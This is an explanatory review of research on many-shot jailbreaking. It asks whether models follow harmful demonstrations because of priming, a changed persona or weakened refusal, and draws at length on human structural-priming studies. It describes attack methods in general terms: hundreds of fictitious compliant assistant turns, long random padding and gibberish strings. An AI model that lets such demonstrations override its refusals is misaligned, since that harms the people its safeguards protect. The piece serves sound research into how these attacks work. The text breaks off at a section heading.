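# Priming or changed intent: why language models follow harmful demonstrations

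## Harmful demonstrations and the explanations of why models follow them

Developers train the large language models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. A model that refuses a harmful request on its own often complies when the prompt (all the text the model receives before it answers) also contains examples of an assistant answering harmful requests. More examples usually make compliance more likely. Researchers still disagree about why. The model may be copying the form of what it has just read. The examples may have changed the character or goal behind its answers. Or a long and unusual prompt may have disrupted whatever makes the model refuse, in which case the examples matter less than they seem to.

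### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token, a word or piece of a word, that might come next. To write, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts a vast body of text well. Good prediction takes more than knowledge of word order. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story about a man whose former colleague asks him to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story sensibly, a model needs some representation of what each of them wants.

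In a chat, the software labels each turn as the user's or the assistant's, and the model continues the text from the start of the assistant's next turn, still by predicting the next word. Harmful demonstrations depend on the fact that nothing in the text shows whether the model wrote an earlier assistant turn or someone else typed it in.

Pretraining gives a model no general habit of refusing, so developers train it further. They may fine-tune it on well-behaved conversations, use preference optimisation to make the preferred answer in a pair more likely than the other, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers with a score. Safety training, the part that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, leaves gaps. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) put 1,404 harmful requests to four models whose weights are public.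 With no examples in the prompt, the models complied with between 10.3 and 33.8 per cent of the requests.

Models also adapt to examples in their prompts, with no change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. For example, if a prompt lists a few English words with their French translations and then one more English word, the model will usually supply the French. A demonstration is such an example written as a chat exchange, in which a user asks something and an assistant answers.

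As a harmless example, suppose developers trained a model never to reveal what is inside a wrapped birthday present. In a harmful demonstration, the user asks what is in the blue parcel and the assistant replies that it holds a scarf. In a benign demonstration, the user asks how to wrap a parcel and the assistant explains. Both show an assistant being helpful, but only the harmful one shows it answering a question it should have refused. The prompt ends with the test question, in which the user asks what is in the red parcel.

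### Many-shot jailbreaking

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. By 2023, researchers had published jailbreaks that used a handful of harmful demonstrations. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) raised the number to hundreds. This was possible because the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, had grown during 2023 from the length of a long essay to that of several novels. The exchanges in the prompts were fictitious, and the model under test had never given the answers attributed to the assistant. On Claude 2.0, a model from the AI company Anthropic, five demonstrations had no effect on requests involving violence, deception, discrimination or regulated goods, but 256 worked consistently.

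The team saw the same tendency in GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which come from three other developers. Around 128 demonstrations were enough to make all the models adopt the demonstrated behaviour. However, this comparison used an easier test, in which the models only had to answer yes or no to questions that probe for traits such as psychopathy. Answering "yes" to such a question is very different from giving usable instructions for a crime.

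Anil and colleagues also tested harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, and found that performance improved with the number of examples along the same kind of curve. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family needed fewer harmful demonstrations than smaller ones. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, connects the two results by noting that larger models tend to be better at in-context learning, so they should be more susceptible to the jailbreak if in-context learning drives it. A defence that stopped models from learning from harmful examples might also stop them from learning from useful ones.

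This link to in-context learning is plausible, but it doesn't show why models follow harmful demonstrations, because "in-context learning" only means that a model adapts to its prompt. A model could adapt by copying the form of earlier answers or by working out what sort of assistant the script portrays.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the number of harmful demonstrations from 32 to 256. The attack success rate peaked at 63.5 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. With the longest prompts, it reached only 10.7 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. Dai and Patel found that compliance rose in three of their four models and barely changed in the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

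These figures use different measures. Dai and Patel report the compliance rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that the model does not refuse. The attack success rate is the share of requests whose answers a judge, usually another model, rates as harmful. A vague, useless reply to a dangerous question counts as compliance but should not count as a successful attack, so the two rates cannot be compared directly.

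Researchers can also study what happens inside a model as it runs. For each word, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a harmfulness direction, which separates the two kinds of request. Moving the activations along a refusal direction makes refusal more or less likely. Researchers test a direction $d$ by steering, which means adding a multiple $m$ of it to the activations $v$ to get $v + m \cdot d$, and then observing the model's behaviour. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), adding refusal directions generally made models refuse requests they would otherwise have accepted, though the size of the effect varied a great deal between model families.

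### Priming

People tend to reuse sentence structures they have just heard or read, which psychologists call structural priming. Someone who has read "the woman gave the man the book" becomes slightly more likely to use that structure in their next sentence, and slightly less likely to use the structure of "gave the book to the man". *Patterns of Priming in Production* (Pucci, Li and Sinclair, 2026) found the same effect in seven language models, which completed a new sentence in a given pattern more often after seeing a sentence with that pattern than without it. A simpler, related effect is contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to give higher probability to words that have appeared in its prompt. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found this even for randomly chosen words, and *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea from single words to whole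 sentences.

Under the priming explanation, harmful demonstrations work in much the same way. The prompt contains dozens of assistant turns that open with an answer and none that opens with an apology, so the next turn becomes more likely to open with an answer too. Once a response has begun compliantly, the most likely continuation is more compliance, as Marks and colleagues note about another kind of jailbreak. The assistant reveals what is in the red parcel because "it holds a ..." is how replies in this script go, and its character and aims need not have changed. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because Pucci and colleagues studied grammar in models without any chat or safety training, and a preference for one sentence pattern over another is much easier to shift than a trained refusal. Priming also accounts more easily for the form of a harmful answer than for its content,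 which the model has to supply from what it learned in training.

### Changed intent

The alternative explanation starts from pretraining, where a model learns to predict text by many different people and so can write in the voice of many different characters. Later training settles it on one of them, the helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) and Marks and colleagues both describe chat models this way. Such a character is called a persona, which *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines as the set of hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Behaviour can vary within a persona, so someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has a single persona as long as their underlying values stay consistent.

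Speakers are consistent, so working out who is speaking helps a model predict what comes next. Harmful demonstrations are evidence about who the speaker is. An assistant that has disclosed the contents of forty parcels is probably not one that keeps such things secret, so a model that predicts its next line well should have it disclose the contents of the forty-first. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat this as belief updating. In their account, the model begins with a low probability for the unwanted persona, each demonstration adds evidence for it, and at some point the model switches to the unwanted behaviour.

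"Changed intent" here means any shift in the persona or goal that governs the model's answers, as opposed to repetition of the demonstrations' form. The shift may be small, as when a model takes its task to be "answer whatever the user asks", or far more worrying, as when it plays a malicious character. The prompt causes the shift without changing the weights, so a new conversation starts with the original persona.

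"Intent" here means the aims of the character whose lines the model writes, not the aims of the user. The term implies nothing about consciousness. Marks and colleagues separate the model from the character, and a reader can discuss what a character in a novel wants without supposing that the book wants anything. A model can also revise its guess about the user while the character's aims stay the same. From the exchanges about parcels, a model might infer that this user bought all the presents and knows what is in them. It would then answer the question about the red parcel even though its character still cared about not spoiling birthdays. From the outside, that answer could look exactly like the answer of an assistant that no longer cared.

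### Weakened refusal

Perhaps neither mechanism is necessary. A prompt with hundreds of demonstrations is very long and unlike most safety training data, so refusal may work less well. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) concluded in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that length mattered more than the content of the examples. They saw refusals fail even after harmless or meaningless text, although most of their prompts also included an anti-safety instruction. *LongSafety* (2025) suggests this may happen because thousands of words of other material distract the model from the harmfulness of the request.

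Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, come closer to isolating length. They gave harmful tasks to AI agents (models that can use software tools) and padded the prompts with up to 200,000 random tokens, but included no harmful demonstrations. Grok 4 Fast refused about 80 per cent of the tasks without padding, and its refusal rate fell to half that or less with padding. GPT-4.1-nano's rate rose from about 5 per cent to about 40 per cent, while GPT-5's stayed high throughout. Length can therefore change how often a model refuses, but it does not reliably make refusals less frequent. Grok 4 Fast also lost the ability to carry out harmless tasks at the same lengths, which suggests a general breakdown more than a fault in refusal alone.

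There is also evidence against a large effect of length. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), models handled openly stated harmful requests safely 100 per cent of the time without surrounding text and 95 per cent of the time inside 64,000 tokens of it. If length were the main reason many-shot jailbreaking works, the safe rate should have dropped much further.

A model's refusal can weaken even when it still recognises a request as harmful, because recognising harm and refusing are separate processes inside the model. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) cites earlier work in which some jailbreaks had this effect. Marks and colleagues discuss a comparable case, in which strings of near-gibberish make models comply. They doubt that such a string gives the model any information about the assistant's character. In their view, the model is still playing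 the same assistant but doing it badly, as a drunk novelist might write a character badly.

### Where the explanations overlap

All three mechanisms could operate at once, since a prompt with 200 harmful demonstrations is repetitive and long as well as informative about the assistant in it. Some explanations also fit more than one mechanism. Chen and colleagues found that the activations for a fixed harmful request move steadily towards the region of harmless ones as demonstrations are added. From this they argue that many-shot jailbreaking is more than semantic priming or distraction, and that the demonstrations act like a brief round of fine-tuning on harmful answers. The comparison rests on a mathematical approximation. Even if it holds, it doesn't settle whether the demonstrations prime the model or change its intent, because real fine-tuning on harmful answers could teach a model a form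 of reply, a different persona, or some of each.

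## Priming and alignment between human speakers

The priming explanation takes its name, and much of its plausibility, from research on human speech. Psychologists have spent four decades measuring how one sentence affects the next, and they know roughly how strong the effect is, how long it lasts and what strengthens it. Some think priming affects only grammar, while others think it also helps build a speaker's whole picture of a situation. If the second group is right, priming would be a better candidate for explaining why a model stops refusing.

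Dell and Ferreira (2016), in *Thirty years of structural priming*, describe an early experiment in which Levelt and Kelter (1982) telephoned Dutch-speaking shopkeepers and asked when they closed. If the question was "At what time do you close?", about 60 per cent of the answers included the preposition, as in "at five". If it was "What time do you close?", only 40 per cent did. The shopkeepers may have been repeating a sentence structure or just the word "at".

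### Bock's picture-description experiments

Kathryn Bock (1986) separated structure from words by using alternations, which are pairs of structures with nearly the same meaning. English speakers can describe the same event in the active voice ("lightning is striking the church") or the passive ("the church is being struck by lightning"). In the dative alternation, they can use a double object ("gave the man the book") or a preposition ("gave the book to the man").

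Participants thought they were taking a memory test. They worked through a long list of sentences and drawings, repeating each sentence aloud and describing each drawing. *The Persistence of Structural Priming* (Bock and Griffin, 2000) used the same method and gives a typical trial. A participant hears and repeats "The car's windshield was struck by a brick", then sees a drawing of an alarm clock waking a boy. Another participant sees the same drawing after the active version, in which a brick struck the windshield. The repeated sentence is the prime and the description is the target.

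Bock found that people describing drawings used the passive more often after a passive prime, and found the same effect with datives. Nothing in the task encouraged this, since the primes were unrelated to the drawings, participants could describe the drawings however they liked, and they had no conversational partner to please.

Mahowald, James and colleagues (2016), in *A meta-analysis of syntactic priming in language production*, combined 343 experimental conditions from 69 papers to estimate the size of the effect. They measured it with an odds ratio. If speakers choose a structure with probability $p_1$ after a prime that has it, and $p_0$ after a prime that has the alternative, then

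$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}.$$

For example, if people use the passive 34 per cent of the time after passive primes and 20 per cent after active ones, the odds are about 0.52 and 0.25, and the odds ratio is about 2.1. The average ratio across experiments was 1.67 when prime and target shared no important words, enough to move a structure from 50 to 63 per cent. With shared words it was 3.26, enough to move it from 50 to 77 per cent. Children may be more susceptible. Kumarage, Donnelly and Kidd (2024), in *A meta-analysis of syntactic priming experiments in children*, estimated an overall shift from 50 to 81 per cent.

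These results look reliable. Mahowald and colleagues found no sign of major p-hacking (reanalysing data until a result looks significant), and they estimated that experiments testing whether priming exists had an 82 per cent chance of detecting it. Experiments on what strengthens or weakens priming were much less reliable, with an estimated 53 per cent chance of detecting an effect.

However, an odds ratio of 1.67 would raise the probability of a rare event only slightly, for example from 1 per cent to about 1.7 per cent. Mahowald and colleagues also left out conditions in which speakers almost always or almost never used a structure, so their average describes people choosing between two structures they were quite willing to use.

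### The signatures of structural priming

Later experiments varied the relationship between prime and target and showed that structural priming has a characteristic pattern, which researchers now also look for in language models.

Priming does not depend on shared words. Bock and Loebell (1990) compared "Susan brought a book to Stella" with "Susan brought a book to study". The sentences sound almost alike, but only the first has the prepositional dative structure, and only the first made participants more likely to say things like "the children are showing a picture to a man". Bock, Dell and colleagues (2007) note that a structure can persist when the speaker switches to another language.

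Shared words make priming stronger, an effect known as the lexical boost. Pickering and Branigan (1998), in *The Representation of Verbs*, gave 36 people booklets of unfinished sentences. One began "The racing driver showed the torn overall", which almost forces a prepositional ending, because people show overalls to someone. Another version began "The racing driver showed the helpful mechanic", which calls for a double object. The next fragment, "The patient showed", left the choice open. When both fragments used the same verb, a structure's share of the completions was 17.2 percentage points higher after a matching prime than after the alternative, compared with 4.4 points when the verbs differed. Changing the verb's tense or number had little effect on priming.

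Because the result for different verbs was weak, Pickering and Branigan tried two primes in a row with a new group of 64 people. The difference rose to about 19 points, even though no verb appeared twice. The comparison is rough because the sentences and participants also changed. Still, it suggests that repetition can make up for a lack of shared words, and a prompt with hundreds of demonstrations contains a lot of repetition.

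Rare structures also prime more strongly than common ones, which psychologists call the inverse frequency effect. Dell and Ferreira cite work by Segaert and colleagues (2016) in which passive primes strongly influenced people's choices, but the more common active primes did not. If the same is true of whole answers, an assistant's compliance with a harmful request should be a strong prime, because safety training makes it rare.

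Finally, priming can last. Bock and Griffin put unrelated sentences between the prime and the drawing and measured how much more often people used a structure after a matching prime. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

| Structure and experiment | No sentences between | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datives, experiment 1 | 5 | 12 | 14 | – | – |
| Datives, experiment 2 | 12 | – | – | 7 | 10 |
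| Actives and passives, experiment 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 | – | – |
| Actives and passives, experiment 2 | 16 | – | – | −5 | 5 |

The datives show priming after ten sentences. The results for actives and passives are much less orderly, so most of the evidence for persistence here comes from the datives. Other researchers have since found long-lasting priming too, and Dell and Ferreira report that the effects of many primes add up and can last at least a week. The lexical boost is much more fragile. In Mahowald and colleagues' analysis, filler between prime and target nearly eliminated the boost but only slightly weakened the rest of the effect.

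### Residual activation and implicit learning

Pickering and Branigan explain priming as leftover activation. In their model, a speaker's mental dictionary is a network in which each verb has a node linked to nodes for the structures it can take. Saying "the man gives the dog a bone" activates the node for "give", the node for the double object and the link between them. This activation fades gradually, so for a while the speaker is more likely to choose the double object over the prepositional form. Priming extends to verbs such as "send" because they link to the same structure node. If the next sentence uses "give" again, the link between the two nodes is also still active, which produces the lexical boost.

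This model explains the boost, but activation that fades quickly should not last for ten sentences, let alone a week. Bock and Griffin therefore favour implicit learning, in which producing a sentence slightly changes the processes that build sentences. Chang, Dell and Bock (2006) built a computer model of this idea. Their network learned grammar by predicting the next word in a sentence and adjusting its connections according to the size of its error. It kept learning while it processed a prime, and the small adjustments made it favour the prime's structure afterwards. A rare structure causes a bigger error and so a bigger adjustment, which explains the inverse frequency effect.

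Evidence from amnesia also supports the learning account. Ferreira and colleagues (2008) found that long-lasting structural priming was intact in people who could not consciously remember sentences they had recently encountered.

Learning in small steps does not explain why the lexical boost is so large and so brief. According to Dell and Ferreira, Chang and colleagues proposed that people briefly remember the wording of the prime, and that this memory adds to the slower effect of learning. Bernolet and colleagues (2016) found that even priming without shared words was considerably stronger immediately after the prime, which also points to a short-lived component. Human priming probably combines brief memory of the sentence with slower learning.

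A chat model has no direct counterpart to that slow change, because its weights stay fixed while it reads a prompt. It also doesn't have to rely on a fading memory of the wording, because the earlier text remains in its context window. A person and a model could therefore show the same signatures for different reasons.

### The interactive alignment account

Bock studied priming outside conversation. In *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*, Pickering and Garrod (2004) argue that priming makes conversation manageable. They propose the interactive alignment account to explain interlocutor alignment, the convergence of two speakers on the same words, structures and ways of seeing a situation. They think a successful conversation depends on the speakers reaching similar situation models, which are mental representations of what the conversation is about, including where and when things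 happen, what causes them and what the people involved intend.

Their main example is a game that Garrod and Anderson (1987) studied, in which two players in separate rooms told each other where they were in a maze. Some pairs described shapes in the maze, such as an "upside down T". Others treated the maze as a network of paths and counted how far along and up they were. The players in each pair came to use the same scheme, usually without discussing it.

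In Pickering and Garrod's explanation, a player who hears a position described as "two along, one up" has to think of the maze in terms of paths to understand it. That way of thinking is now active, so the listener is more likely to use it in the next description. Hearing that description reinforces the same scheme in the first player. The pair's descriptions stabilize only once both players are speaking and listening in the same terms.

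The same process works on words, grammar and pronunciation, and a match at one level encourages a match at others. In an experiment by Branigan and colleagues (2000), an actor and a participant took turns describing pictures. The participant tended to copy the actor's sentence structure, especially when both descriptions used the same verb. Cleland and Pickering (2003) found that related meanings also make copying more likely. People were more likely to say "the sheep that's red" after "the goat that's red" than after "the book that's red".

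Sometimes the process fails, as when two people talk about "John" without realising that they mean different Johns. Pickering and Garrod suggest that speakers first try simple repairs, such as asking about a description that doesn't fit. In their view, speakers need to work out what the other person knows or believes only when these repairs fail.

If priming can spread from words to a way of understanding a situation, a run of compliant answers might do more to a model than make another compliant opening likely. But two speakers can understand a situation in the same way, including what each of them wants, without adopting each other's goals. Pickering and Garrod note that two people arguing over whether the Conservatives or Labour should govern Britain must agree on what the parties are and roughly what they stand for. A player could also lie about a position in the maze while using the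 partner's way of describing it.

### Choosing words for a particular partner

People may also repeat an expression because they have tacitly agreed on it. Brennan and Clark (1996) call such an agreement a conceptual pact, a temporary understanding between two people about how to think of an object. In their experiments, one person described pictures so that another could arrange them. When the set contained several shoes, speakers needed a precise name such as "pennyloafer". When a later set contained only one shoe, "shoe" would have been enough, but speakers often kept the longer name. With a new partner, they were more likely to go back to "shoe".

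A speaker's own recent use of "pennyloafer" should prime the word regardless of who is listening, so simple priming does not explain why the partner mattered. Brennan and Metzing (2004) object that the interactive alignment account leaves out this flexible, partner-specific processing. In an earlier experiment (2003), they found it in listeners as well. Listeners were slower to find an object when a familiar partner replaced its established name with a new one than when a newcomer used the same new name.

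People's beliefs about a conversation partner affect how much they copy the partner's words, even when those words stay the same. Branigan and colleagues (2011) had participants take turns naming pictures with a partner whose responses were scripted, and which some believed was a person and others a computer. Both groups tended to repeat the partner's word choices, but those who believed it was a computer did so more, and more still if they thought the computer was basic. They were probably adapting to what they thought it could understand. A person's role in the conversation also matters. Pickering and Garrod cite an experiment in which speakers copied the structure of a sentence less when they had overheard it than when it had been addressed to them.

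Shintel and Nusbaum (2004) disputed the claim that interlocutor alignment is automatic and effortless, pointing out that even basic speech perception uses mental resources. Barr was more sympathetic in *Is language processing different in dialogue?* (2004). His research with Keysar found that speakers and listeners are strongly egocentric, which makes more sense if they already represent things in much the same way. In *The interactive-alignment model*, Pickering and Garrod replied to their critics by defending a minimal role for modelling the other person. When they restated the theory two years later, they also discussed the decision not to align.

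The experiments best fit a mixed view. Participants copied both the supposed human and the supposed computer, so there may well be a general tendency to repeat, but how much they copied depended on which partner they believed they had. Repeated words in a transcript would not show which process was responsible. Brennan and Clark could tell only because they changed the partner and kept the objects the same.

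### Syntax in ordinary conversation

Most of this evidence comes from laboratory tasks in which speakers describe one picture after another. Healey, Purver and Howes (2014), in *Divergence in Dialogue*, instead studied everyday conversation in two collections of recorded British speech, one with 6,616 turns from 92 people and the other with 95,169 from 2,020 people. For each turn, they measured how much of its grammatical structure also appeared in the other speaker's previous five turns. They then built artificial conversations by mixing each person's real turns with random turns from elsewhere, to estimate how much overlap to expect by chance.

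Repeating a word often means repeating the grammar around it, so the researchers also adjusted for shared words. After that adjustment, people reused their own structures no more often than expected by chance. In the turn straight after another person's, they reused that person's structures less often than expected by chance. The differences were small, at 0.024 and 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, but in the opposite direction from what priming predicts. Over the next few turns, the overlap rose back to about chance.

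Healey and colleagues think people diverge because a good reply usually has to do something new. In one of their examples, one speaker mentions that it is Eileen's anniversary and the other answers "Oh bugger Eileen!", which repeats the name in a sentence with a completely different purpose.

This result is compatible with Bock's. Her participants had a fixed meaning to convey and two convenient ways to convey it, while a person answering a question can rarely reuse the question's grammar. Healey and colleagues conclude that the demands of conversation overwhelm structural priming, which leaves open whether priming still operates in conversation. Their results are a bigger problem for Pickering and Garrod, whose account requires priming to be strong enough to keep speakers aligned in ordinary dialogue. Dell and Ferreira regard structural priming as beyond doubt, but they limit their claim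 that the effects are "not small" to experiments.

Other studies of recorded speech give mixed results. Healey and colleagues cite work by Reitter and colleagues in which people repeated each other's syntax more often than chance when describing routes face to face, but less often than chance in telephone conversations. A separate study of the same telephone recordings found that people repeated three of five sentence types more often than chance. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (2026), a study of conversations between people and language models, cites research on collaborative problem solving in which speakers' words and grammar became less alike over time while their meanings became more alike, so people can evidently reach a shared understanding without copying each other's sentences.

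### Priming goals and behaviour

Psychologists have also claimed that words can prime what people do. Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996) asked students to make sentences out of scrambled words. For some of the students, several of the words were associated with old age, such as "Florida" and "wrinkle". An experimenter then secretly timed the students as they walked down a corridor. Those who had seen the words associated with old age took about a second longer than the others to walk just under ten metres.

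Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012) repeated the experiment with 120 people, using infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch, and found no difference in walking speed. In a further experiment, they told some experimenters to expect slow walking and others to expect fast walking. The old-age words slowed participants only when the experimenter expected slow walking, so the original result may have depended partly on cues that experimenters gave unknowingly.

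Studies that tried to prime goals, rather than behaviors such as walking slowly, have also had replication problems. Bargh and colleagues (2001) reported that people did better on a demanding task after reading words such as "strive", supposedly because the words activated a goal to perform well. Harris and colleagues (2013) repeated two of the experiments, with 98 and 66 participants, and found no such benefit.

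O'Donnell and colleagues (2018) ran a much larger test of the claim that thinking about professors makes people better at trivia than thinking about football hooligans. They combined results from 23 laboratories and 4,493 participants and found a difference of 0.14 per cent, compared with 13 per cent in the original study.

Some evidence does support priming. Weingarten and colleagues (2016) pooled 133 studies of how incidental words affect behaviour and found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation. But pooling cannot correct flaws in the original experiments, and the trivia result shows how far an effect can shrink when many laboratories follow an agreed plan.

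These doubts apply much less to structural priming. As Healey and colleagues point out, it involves simple grammatical patterns, short delays and choices that people rarely notice they are making. Its strong record is therefore not evidence that reading about a goal makes someone adopt it. Even in the studies that Weingarten and colleagues pooled, priming had a larger effect when people already valued the goal. An assistant whose intent changed would instead be adopting a goal that its training had opposed.

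## Structural priming in language models

Researchers can look for priming in the probabilities a language model gives to words and in the text it writes. They call the first comprehension and the second production, following the same division in research on humans. "Comprehension" here does not imply that a model understands what it reads.

### The two measures

For the comprehension measure, the researcher writes both the prime and the target. Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, give the example of the target "The baker gave the lady the cake", which is a double object. It can follow a prime with the same structure, "The girl gave the boy the ball", or one with the prepositional structure, "The girl gave the ball to the boy". The priming effect is

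$$\log P(\text{target} \mid \text{matching prime}) - \log P(\text{target} \mid \text{non-matching prime}).$$

If the model gives the target a probability of 3 in a billion after the matching prime and 2 in a billion after the other prime, the effect is $\log 3 - \log 2$, or about 0.41. An effect of zero would mean no priming. The target is the same both times, so it doesn't matter whether "baker" and "cake" are unusual words.

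To measure production, the researcher gives the model the prime and the beginning of the target, "The baker gave the", and the model finishes the sentence. If 12 out of 100 completions are double objects after the double-object prime and 5 out of 100 are after the other prime, the effect is 7 percentage points.

The two measures can give very different results. If a prime raises the probability of a sentence from one in a million to three in a million, the comprehension effect is large (about 1.1), but the model will still almost never write the sentence. Compliance rates count what models write, so production experiments are the better guide to how models respond to harmful demonstrations.

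### Priming in the probabilities

Some early studies fine-tuned a model on sentences with a particular structure and then tested it on related sentences. This changes the weights, much as implicit learning is thought to change a speaker. In *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021), Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues kept the weights fixed and put the primes in the text before the target, a method they compare to residual activation in people. The models showed priming, which was stronger after several primes, when the prime was close to the target, and when the two sentences shared words or had related meanings. According to Jumelet and colleagues, later studies also found priming from one language to another. Repeated words can hardly explain that, so models must represent something about structure.

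The inverse frequency effect appears in models too. *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?* (Zhou, Frank and McCoy, 2024) found it with datives, and it was stronger in larger models. Some researchers think that in-context learning resembles the implicit learning that may explain human priming, with the model in effect correcting for its prediction errors as it reads. The inverse frequency effect fits this view. It would also fit a model that treats each sentence as evidence about the writer, because an unexpected sentence is more informative than an expected one. So even if rare, compliant answers are especially powerful demonstrations, that alone will not show whether the cause is priming or changed intent.

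### Priming in what models write

Pucci and colleagues tested whether these shifts in probability affect the text that models generate. They used seven base models, which are pretrained but not trained to act as assistants. The models came from the Phi, Gemma, EuroLLM and Qwen families and had between 1.7 and 9 billion weights. Each prompt contained a prime and the beginning of a new sentence, such as "The student sent the". The model continued the text, and the researchers kept the first sentence it completed.

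They compared these completions with three baselines, in which the new sentence followed nothing, a non-dative sentence, or a dative with the other structure. In the main comparison, the prime and the new sentence were unrelated and shared no nouns or verbs. In a separate "coherent" condition, the new sentence began with a person from the prime. The table gives the average percentage of completions with each structure across the seven models.

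| Text before the new sentence | Prepositional completions | Double-object completions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.1 | 2.6 |
| A sentence that is not a dative | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| An unrelated dative with the other structure | 19.9 | 4.3 |
| An unrelated dative with the same structure | 27.3 | 9.0 |
| A coherent dative with the same structure | 33.3 | 21.2 |

In every model, an unrelated matching prime produced more matching completions than any of the baselines did, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the baseline. Prepositional completions were 18 points more common after a matching prime than after no prime. More than half of that increase also appeared after a double-object prime, which has the wrong structure, so only about 7 points depended on the match in structure. Apparently a sentence about someone giving something to someone makes another such sentence more likely, however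 it is phrased.

The evidence for an inverse frequency effect depends on whether priming is measured as a relative or an absolute change. Compared with a prime of the other structure, a matching prime roughly doubled the share of double-object completions, the rarer structure, but raised the share of prepositional completions by only about a third. In absolute terms, prepositional completions gained more, 7 percentage points compared with 5, though that difference was only borderline significant.

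Counting only the completions that used one of the two structures allows a rough comparison with people. On average, the prepositional structure made up about 86 per cent of these completions after an unrelated prepositional prime and 69 per cent after an unrelated double-object prime. That gives an odds ratio of about 2.9, compared with the human average of 1.67 for sentences that share no important words. This is weak evidence that models are easier to prime, because people and models completed different sentences in different experiments, and Pucci and colleagues collected no human completions.

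The exact percentages are also somewhat uncertain, because the classifier that Pucci and colleagues trained to label the completions by structure made many errors. They checked it against their own labels for three of the models. Depending on the model, 28 to 50 per cent of the sentences it labelled as prepositional datives were something else, and it missed 35 to 42 per cent of the double objects. Such errors would create a false priming effect only if they were more common after some primes than others.

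The results were weaker in a sample of 2,700 completions that the researchers labelled by hand. Prepositional completions rose from 6 per cent with no context to 22 per cent after an unrelated matching prime in Phi-2, from 11 to 19 per cent in Gemma-2-2B, and from 6 to 15 per cent in EuroLLM-1.7B. Only the rise in Phi-2 was statistically reliable. Double-object completions rose by one or two points. Neither structure was reliably more common after a matching prime than after a non-dative sentence in any of the models. Each percentage comes from only 100 completions, so the sample could easily miss effects of the size in the table. The sample gives the main result some support, mostly for the prepositional structure.

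All of this concerns one pair of structures in English. *Towards Human Cognition* (Xiao, Bennie and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 structures in models that describe images. Each model received a prime sentence and a randomly chosen picture, and wrote a description of the picture. The researchers then compared the description's grammar with that of the prime and that of a sentence with the same meaning as the prime but a different structure. The descriptions moved towards the prime's structure when the prompt included a prime, so production priming is probably not limited to datives.

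### Repeated form, words and meaning

Coherence increased the double object most, from 9 per cent of completions after unrelated primes to 21 per cent after coherent ones. The hand-labelled sample showed the same pattern, with reliable increases in two of the three models. But coherence changed two things at once, because the new sentence was about someone in the prime and repeated the word for that person. In one example, the prime was "The princess gave the man a book", the new sentence began "The man gave", and the model added "a girl a book". The completion copies the prime's structure, but also the book and the idea of giving it away.

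Pucci and colleagues found that completions with the same structure as the prime also tended to be more like it in words and meaning. They measured shared vocabulary by dividing the number of distinct words that appeared in both texts by the number that appeared in either. To compare meaning, they used other models to turn each text into a list of numbers, then calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. In Phi-2, the similarity in meaning to an unrelated prime was 0.26 for completions with a different structure and 0.36 for those with the same structure. After coherent primes, the figures were 0.36 and 0.48. Across the seven models, completions that matched the prime's structure scored about one standard deviation higher for shared words and about half a standard deviation higher for meaning.

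Part of this overlap follows from the shared structure itself. A prepositional completion will often share the word "to" with its prime, and two datives usually both describe someone transferring something to someone else. The rest could arise because repeating the prime's words makes its structure more likely, or because repeating its structure makes its words more likely. The experiment did not vary one while holding the other fixed, and Pucci and colleagues don't claim to know which influences the other.

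Even in harmless sentences about princesses and books, completions that repeat form tend to repeat content as well. A harmful answer that resembles the demonstrations in content could therefore be a product of priming rather than changed intent. This makes it harder to explain why a model followed harmful demonstrations by checking whether it copied their form or their purpose.

### Differences from human priming

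People and models don't always respond to the same features of a prime. Sinclair, Klimovich-Gray and colleagues compared the two in *Structural priming in humans and large language models* (2026). As Pucci and colleagues describe the results, models predicted human priming less well when the prime and target shared function words, such as "the" and "to". This may mean that repeated words affect models more than people. In Bock and Loebell's experiment, for instance, sharing the word "to" was not enough to prime people. For individual sentences, the effects in people and models sometimes went in different directions.

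In comprehension tests, models tend to show stronger priming for double-object datives than for prepositional ones. Jumelet and colleagues confirmed this in a wide range of models and called it surprising, since people usually show the opposite pattern. They found that inverse frequency effects could predict the models' pattern.

If models are more sensitive to repeated words than people are, the human evidence may underestimate how strongly a repetitive prompt can affect them. The demonstrations in a many-shot prompt often have similar openings and layouts, which gives a model plenty of exact wording to repeat. But this sensitivity could also limit how far the effect spreads, because a model that mainly reuses wording might copy the opening of an answer without becoming more likely to provide the rest.

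### Chat models

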